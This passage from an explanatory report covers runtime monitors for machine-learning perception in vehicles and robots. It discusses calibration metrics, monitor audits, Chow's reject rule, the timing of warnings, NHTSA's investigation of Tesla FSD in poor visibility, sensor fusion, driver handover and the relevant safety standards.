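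A broken assumption does not always lead to an accident, so the combined probability is a lower bound on the chance that the system is safe. If the combined probability is 0.684 and the system stays safe 18% of the time when an assumption fails, the chance that it is safe is 0.684 + 0.316 × 0.18, or about 0.74.

### Errors on the dangerous side

For a safety monitor, too much confidence is worse than too little. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore define conservative calibration error (CCE), which counts only overconfidence. For a monitor $M$ and an assumption $A$,

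$$\text{CCE} = \max_{p}\,\bigl[\,p - P(A \mid M = p)\,\bigr]$$

The CCE is the largest amount by which the stated confidence exceeds the true probability. A monitor is conservative if its CCE is zero or negative. The earlier classifier was right 85% of the time at scores of both 0.95 and 0.70. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.12, which includes the underconfidence at 0.70. Its CCE is 0.10 and comes only from the overconfidence at 0.95.

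For two assumptions, the team proved a limit on the ECE of the product. If the calibration error of the two monitors is at most $e_1$ and $e_2$ at every score, then

$$\text{ECE} \le \max\Bigl[\,4e_1e_2,\ \sqrt{\text{Var}(M_1)\,\text{Var}(M_2)} + e_1 + e_2 + e_1e_2\Bigr]$$

With errors of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.2, the limit is about 0.14. The proof requires that the assumptions are independent once the combined confidence is known, that each monitor contains all the relevant information about its own assumption, and that knowing the combined confidence does not make the monitors' outputs more variable.

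They also proved that the combined monitor's CCE can't be larger for safety than for the assumptions themselves. This is because the safety proof rules out accidents while all the assumptions hold, so the system is safe at least as often as they hold.

### A car on a hill and a vehicle under water

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, an underpowered car must climb a hill within 110 time steps, first driving up the opposite slope to gain speed. In the second, an underwater vehicle must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle's state was one the proof covered, and another whether the vehicle moved as the model predicted. The team deliberately broke the assumptions, for example by making the hill steeper in some runs or giving the underwater vehicle a 33% chance of a stuck fin.

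The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety, averaged over 20 random splits of the data. AUROC here measures how well a monitor separates safe cases from unsafe ones.

| Monitor | Car: ECE | Car: CCE | Car: AUROC | Underwater: ECE | Underwater: CCE | Underwater: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.316 | 0.796 |
| Movement only | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.317 | 0.659 |
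| Product of both | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.184 | 0.821 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.143 | 0.829 |

Multiplying the two monitors' outputs improved every measure for the car. For the underwater vehicle, it greatly reduced overconfidence but ranked cases only slightly better than the state monitor alone. Logistic regression, which learns how to weight the two monitors, was better calibrated overall than multiplication, but it needs recordings in which both monitors ran together. Multiplication doesn't need such recordings, so separate teams can develop the monitors.

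A CCE of 0.18 is still large, since it means that in some range of scores the system was safe 18 percentage points less often than the monitor's confidence implied. The team then recalibrated the monitors, penalizing overconfidence four times as heavily as underconfidence. For the underwater vehicle, this lowered the product's CCE from 0.184 to −0.080 but raised its ECE from 0.107 to 0.310. For the car, CCE barely changed because the movement monitor, though more cautious on average, became less cautious at scores above 0.9. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a monitor for early warning, not for the final decision about safety.

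Each system had only two assumptions, and neither system used camera images. A car on a public road depends on many more assumptions, and the combined number leaves out any that the engineers forgot to list.

### Do internal activations help?

A monitor could also read a network's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. These might contain signs of trouble that don't show in the output. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested this on two models in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. LaneSegNet draws a map of the lanes from seven cameras, and VAD plans a car's path for the next three seconds.

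They trained small networks to predict failures from the activations. They then trained comparable monitors on information available outside the model, which was the predicted lanes for LaneSegNet, and the planned path, the car's motion and the driving command for VAD. Finally, they gave a monitor both kinds of information. The table shows the AUROC for telling failures from successes:

| Failure | Activations | Outside information | Both |
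|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet: lanes off by more than 0.5 m on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| VAD: path more than 2 m from the human driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: final direction off by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| VAD: path touches the road boundary when the human driver's does not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The activations predicted failures, but outside information predicted them better, and adding the activations to it gave no statistically clear improvement. As expected, the planned path helps to predict how far that path will be from a human driver's. The road boundary is a stricter test because the monitor with outside information had no map of the boundary, yet that monitor still did better.

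The high figures for direction are misleading because the monitors had mostly learned to recognise turns, not to detect which turns VAD got wrong. VAD's direction is rarely wrong on straight roads and often wrong in turns, so the driving command alone reached 0.795. On strongly curved paths, where most of these errors happen, every monitor was close to chance.

The audit doesn't show whether the monitors would work in new places. Advani and colleagues trained them on the datasets' training scenes and tested them on the official validation scenes, and they list distribution shift as one of the open questions. In an unfamiliar city, the outside information might remain the better guide, or the activations might become more useful. A monitor that has learned to associate turns with errors would probably still warn during turns but could miss a new kind of error on a straight road.

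### Who monitors the monitor?

A monitor trained on the same images as the vision network can make the same mistakes, just as every member of the ensemble classified a horse-drawn cart as a lorry. Antonante and colleagues warn that this can also happen when a monitor compares two classifiers trained on similar data.

Suppose the network is wrong in 1 frame out of 1,000 and the monitor misses 5% of these errors. One frame in 20,000 then contains an undetected error. If 30% of the errors come from gaps in training data that the network and monitor share, and the monitor misses all of those, it misses 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 33.5%, of errors overall. About 1 frame in 3,000 then contains an undetected error, nearly seven times as many. Adding another network to check the monitor doesn't help if it learned from the same data.

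One option is a monitor trained on different data. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) had three general-purpose vision-language models classify 34,912 frames from robot recordings as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Qwen was the best classifier and had the most reliable confidence, but InternVL gave better early warnings in several set-ups, so the most accurate monitor may warn too late. Because the study used recordings, no robot acted on the warnings. General-purpose models can also have the same gaps in training as the network they check, since both may have learned from similar photographs.

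A stronger reply is to end the chain with a component that doesn't learn. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that runs several AI models in parallel and uses a vote to exclude outputs that differ strongly from the others. A separate monitor looks for objects outside the training data. When it finds one, the car switches to fixed rules that group laser points into clusters and fit simple shapes to them, such as a rectangle for a vehicle and a cylinder for a pedestrian. These rules could detect a cart as an obstacle without having learned what a cart is. But the car switches to them only if the monitor recognises that the cart is unfamiliar, and the monitor can miss it.

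Running a simple check all the time avoids that dependence. Ferreira and colleagues describe a robot that compares its braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. Engineers can test such a rule thoroughly. But a laser reading alone doesn't distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, so a car that should stop for pedestrians but only slow down for vehicles would have to stop for both and would brake far too often.

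Another check that doesn't depend on training data is whether the detections are physically possible. An obstacle can't vanish in the middle of a sensor's view, and a vehicle can't move farther between two frames than its engine and brakes allow. In the simulated crossing, a rule that deer don't vanish could have kept the alarm on after the radar lost the animal. But such a rule can't help with an object that no sensor ever detected, and physical checks won't catch a lorry that the network labels "bus" in every frame, because its motion is still possible.

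Checks based on different sensors, simple geometry and physics are best at confirming whether something is there, where it is and how it moves. They are much weaker at confirming what it is. If a system acts on the label "missile launcher", a truck mislabelled as a launcher could pass every one of these checks.

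## When to act, warn or hand over control

Even a perfect monitor only produces a number or an alarm, so designers must decide in advance what the system does next. It can carry on, warn a person, or switch to a fallback, a safer behaviour that doesn't rely on the doubtful perception. The right choice depends on the consequences of each option and how much time is left.

### Chow's rule

The standard answer for a single decision comes from the engineer C. K. Chow, who published *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* in 1970. Chow compared the cost of a wrong answer, $C_e$, with the cost of declining to answer and leaving the case to someone else, $C_d$. A right answer costs nothing. If the answer is right with probability $p$, acting on it costs $(1-p)\,C_e$ on average, while deferring always costs $C_d$. Acting is therefore cheaper when

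$$(1-p)\,C_e < C_d, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 1 - \frac{C_d}{C_e}$$

If deferring is 5% as bad as an error, the threshold is 0.95. The same rule gives the earlier threshold of 0.9 for an action that gains 1 unit when right and loses 9 when wrong. Compared with a right action, an error leaves the system 10 units worse off and doing nothing leaves it 1 unit worse off, so the threshold is 1 − 1/10.

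Suppose that an error carries a loss of 100 units and deferring carries a loss of 5. In fog, a car's classifier outputs a confidence score of 0.97, but its answers at that score are right only 80% of the time. The car acts because the score is above 0.95. If the score were accurate, the average loss from acting would be 3 units, which is less than 5. The true average is 20, four times the loss from deferring.

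Underconfidence does much less harm. If the classifier reports 0.80 but is right 97% of the time, the car defers at a loss of 5 when acting would have had an expected loss of 3. With these losses, a needless deferral adds at most 5 units per decision, but a needless action can add up to 95.

The rule assumes that the score equals the probability of being right in the current operating context, which was false in the fog. It also assumes that all errors are equally harmful, but hitting a cow on a motorway is much worse than braking for nothing. When errors differ this much, designers have to compare the expected harm of each action instead of using a single threshold.

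Chow's rule also assumes that deferring is safe, but a driver who takes over in fog can fail too. If the driver fails a quarter of the time, the expected loss from deferring is 5 + 0.25 × 100 = 30 units, and the threshold falls to 0.70. A car that is right 80% of the time should then keep driving, because its expected loss is only 20 units. Both losses are high, though, and the car would do better to slow down, which makes errors less harmful.

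### Warnings that come too late

Chow's rule leaves out time. A correct warning is useless if the driver can no longer act on it.

Take a car on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a stopped vehicle in its lane. The driver needs 2.5 seconds to react to a warning and start braking, and the brakes then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, a hard stop on a dry road. With speed $v$, reaction time $t$ and deceleration $a$, the car needs

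$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 75 + 64 = 139 \text{ metres}$$

| Distance to the stopped vehicle when the warning sounds | Time left at 108 km/h | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 6.7 s | the car stops with 61 m to spare |
| 139 m | 4.6 s | the car just stops |
| 100 m | 3.3 s | the car hits the vehicle at 84 km/h |
| 50 m | 1.7 s | the car hits it at 108 km/h, before the driver has started to brake |

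If the fog hides everything beyond 100 metres, even a perfect detector cannot warn the driver of the stopped vehicle in time. The monitor has to respond to the fog itself, before the vehicle appears. If the car then slows to 86 km/h, the driver can stop within 100 metres. A distracted driver who needs 6 seconds to react could do so only from 51 km/h or less.

The monitor's delay also uses up distance. Waiting for ten suspicious frames in a row removes some false alarms, but at ten frames per second it takes a second, during which the vehicle travels 30 metres.

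### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

A US investigation of Tesla is largely about warnings of this kind. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes the car, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Tesla began removing the front radar from its cars in May 2021 and moved to cameras alone, reportedly against the advice of its own engineers.

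The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" during the change and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. In this report's terms, the system is a runtime monitor, meant to recognise that something has impaired the cameras and to alert the driver.

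On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD in poor visibility had a fatal crash. Tesla filed the required crash report on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update to the monitor the next day. That October, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation based on four crashes. By March 2026 it had counted nine, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, with one person killed and another injured.

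NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the monitor did not detect the impaired view, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so there was no confidence score to compare with a threshold.

Nine crashes are too few and too selectively chosen to estimate the monitor's error rate. NHTSA collected them because something had gone wrong, and its summaries don't include how often the monitor warned drivers in time or how far FSD drove in fog. The count may also be too low. Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently.

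Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the updated monitor "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Affecting a crash doesn't necessarily mean preventing it, so three is best read as the most the update could have prevented. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. In a second summary with the same title, it extended its concern to the updated monitor and added six more incidents for review.

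### The regulator's questions about timing

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One request splits the time before a handover into the intervals that decide whether a warning is useful:

1. from the moment something that obscures the view appears to the moment the system recognises it;
2. from that recognition to the decision to stay engaged or to disengage;
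3. from the first detection to any alert;
4. from the alert to disengagement.

At 108 km/h, the car travels 30 metres in each second of these intervals. NHTSA also asked what the car does before the system disengages, such as braking, and how long before each crash the last visibility alert came. It asked for a list of the conditions that the system can't recognise, but Tesla can list only those whose effects it has already discovered.

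NHTSA also asked for the confidence value that triggers each alert, for counts of the monitor's correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and for the number of training pictures that showed fog, glare and dust. It wanted to know whether Tesla's changes to reduce false detections and needless braking had increased misses. A threshold set to avoid needless alerts in clear weather can cause the monitor to miss far too many failures in fog.

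In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the sound. The letter asks why, and what studies Tesla had done on how the change affects drivers. Removing the sound is a concern because Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), who pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, found that drivers took over faster after a sound or a vibration than after a purely visual request.

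Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved eight of them to 23 September, including those on alert timing in each crash, alert thresholds and false alarms. The answer on the general time intervals was still due in August. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* notes that the agency usually completes this stage within 18 months, which would mean by about September 2027, and then closes the case or presses for a recall. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither.

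Tesla released version 15 of FSD in late November 2026, so much of the evidence concerns versions that many cars no longer run. The investigation has not yet established whether the newer versions give earlier warnings in fog.

### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla makes several arguments for using only cameras. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Elon Musk, its chief executive, reasons that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. On an investor call transcribed in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), he also cited price, saying that a Tesla probably costs 20% to 25% as much as a car from the robotaxi company Waymo, which he said had chosen an expensive set of sensors.

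Musk argues that disagreement between sensors increases risk because it is unclear which one to trust. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving* (2025) quotes him asking in a post that year, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" In private messages to Electrek in 2021, he had conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but claimed that no such radar existed. Electrek replied that it did, and such radar is now common on self-driving cars.

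Tesla said in April 2025 that direct photon counting, which works from the camera sensor's light readings, eliminates the loss of performance from glare. NHTSA wrote in March 2026 that it didn't know when Tesla had deployed the method or which cars had it, and in July it asked for test results. Fog and dust are a different problem even if the method solves glare, because they scatter light before it reaches the camera.

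The usual answer to Musk's question is that neither sensor has to win. Software can weight each measurement by its precision. If a camera and a radar measure the distance to a lorry with independent errors of typical size $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$, the best combined estimate is

$$\hat{d} = \frac{d_c/\sigma_c^2 + d_r/\sigma_r^2}{1/\sigma_c^2 + 1/\sigma_r^2}$$

If the camera's typical error is 4 metres and the radar's is 1 metre, the combined error is 0.97 metres, slightly better than the radar alone. If fog raises the camera's error to 20 metres while the software still assumes 4, the combined error rises to 1.5 metres, worse than the radar alone. Musk therefore has a point, and Electrek agrees that badly combined sensors add noise. But the noise arises because the software underestimates the camera's error, and the combined estimate is still about 13 times as accurate as the camera alone.

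A radar can also be useful without a combined estimate. When it reports an object and the camera reports an empty road, the car can slow down without knowing which is right. If missing a real object is 50 times as bad as slowing for nothing, slowing is worthwhile whenever the radar is right in more than 2% of such disagreements. However, ordinary car radar measures height poorly, so a metal bridge can look like a stopped vehicle, and braking suddenly for it on a motorway can cause a crash.

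Waymo argues for using several kinds of sensor. It told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that when it trained its models, visibility was far better with cameras, radar and lidar together than with any of them removed. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, accepts that cameras might roughly match human drivers but, according to TechRadar, expects their safety to level off "way too early". Waymo has a commercial interest in this conclusion, as Tesla has in the opposite one, and Axios gives no figures for the training result.

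Tesla's files may hold better evidence. Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Electrek concludes that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss. That is plausible, but the contents are not public, and the title alone is weak evidence. No published analysis shows how many of the nine crashes radar would have prevented.

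### Comparing the fallbacks

The motorway example gives a way to compare the options. The car again approaches a stopped vehicle at 108 km/h, in fog that hides everything beyond 100 metres:

| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| The car warns the driver when the vehicle appears | it hits the vehicle at 84 km/h |
| The car brakes by itself, half a second after the vehicle appears | it stops after 79 m |
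| The car slows to 86 km/h on entering the fog, and the driver brakes when the vehicle appears | it just stops |
| A radar detects the vehicle at 200 m, and the car warns the driver | it stops with 61 m to spare |
| The car stops in its lane on entering the fog | it avoids the vehicle but becomes an obstacle for the next driver |

Slowing down is the most forgiving response. It shortens the braking distance, makes a crash less severe and gives every other check more time. The car only has to detect that it can't see well, without identifying what is ahead. The risk is that traffic behind won't slow down, so the car has to slow early and gently, which again requires an early warning.

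Automatic braking reacts faster than a driver, but it depends on the camera whose output is in doubt. If the detector misses a stopped vehicle in fog, the car doesn't brake.

Stopping worked for the simulated aircraft on its runway because nothing was following it. On a motorway, stopping can be the most dangerous choice. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal American crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons in its reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cars had stopped as a precaution, misread the road or had some other fault. A system that stops as a fallback needs a place to stop, such as a hard shoulder, and perception that still works well enough to get there.

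Radar is largely unaffected by glare and passes through fog far better than light does. Lidar emits its own light, so it works in the dark, but Musk points out that it has trouble in snow, rain and dust because they scatter its pulses. Neither can read a sign or a traffic light's colour as a camera does. A car with impaired cameras and a working radar can follow its lane slowly or brake safely, but it shouldn't cross a junction.

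### Handing over to a person

Designers often treat the driver as the final fallback, but how well this works depends on what the driver was doing before the alert. In the simulator study *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), drivers asked to resume control when there was no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A car travelling at 108 km/h covers about 770 metres in 25.7 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers react faster in an emergency, but a driver who has taken the wheel may not yet understand the situation.

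Reliable automation makes the handover harder, because drivers who rarely need to intervene stop watching. Digital Trends (2026) describes a crash on 13 October 2026 in Fairfield, California. A Tesla drove through a motorway closure marked with cones and flares and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but they have not confirmed that it was active at the moment of impact.

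Tesla checks the driver's attention mainly with a camera in the cabin. Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, this check doesn't activate in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Bright sun can therefore disable the check, because drivers put on sunglasses, at the same time as its glare impairs the cameras that watch the road.

Stronger alerts have a mixed record. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US to make the alerts in Autopilot, its simpler driving aid, more prominent and to add checks on driver attention. The following April, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, citing crashes in cars that already had it.

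The on-screen display can also mislead a driver about what the car sees. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15's 'Reality View' has one complaint* (2026) explains that the new version draws its picture of the road with a diffusion model that runs separately from the driving model. The picture is a fraction of a second behind the road. A sharp image is therefore poor evidence that the driving model can see, and a generated image could look plausible even where the cameras recorded little.

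A human fallback is most reliable when the person has time and information that the system lacks, as when an analyst has a second satellite image and an hour to study it. A driver who looks up two seconds before a collision has no extra time and sees only the same fog as the system.

### What the safety standards require

Traditional safety engineering for cars deals with broken parts, but the crashes under investigation may not involve any, since a working camera can still record only glare. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such cases. It calls on manufacturers to identify the conditions that can trigger dangerous behaviour in a system without faults, and to test the system in them. It sorts driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and aims to reduce the hazardous ones, known and unknown, until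 the remaining risk is acceptable.

Under ISO 21448, manufacturers can respond to a weakness by improving the sensors, restricting where the function works or handing control to the driver. They must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention, and keep watching for new hazards after the cars are on the road.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds requirements for machine learning in road vehicles. Developers must derive safety requirements for the learned component, show that the training and test data cover the conditions of use, and assemble the evidence into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also monitor the component in the field and reassess the argument when the data or the model changes.

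The European Union Aviation Safety Agency gives more specific guidance on monitoring in its concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024. The agency expects applicants to define the operational design domain of the learned component, including the range and distribution of its inputs. In service, the system should check that its inputs stay inside that domain and that its outputs stay within the expected performance, and it should warn the user of unsafe conditions early enough for them to act. The guidance is not legally binding and covers systems that assist people or work alongside them.

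None of these documents sets a confidence threshold or a number of seconds for every system. The manufacturer has to choose and justify the values, so two companies can follow the same standard and warn drivers at very different moments. United Nations Regulation 157 does set a minimum time for automated lane keeping. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car normally has to keep driving for at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins a manoeuvre to minimise risk. At 108 km/h, the car travels 300 metres in that time, and it must still be able to perceive the road.
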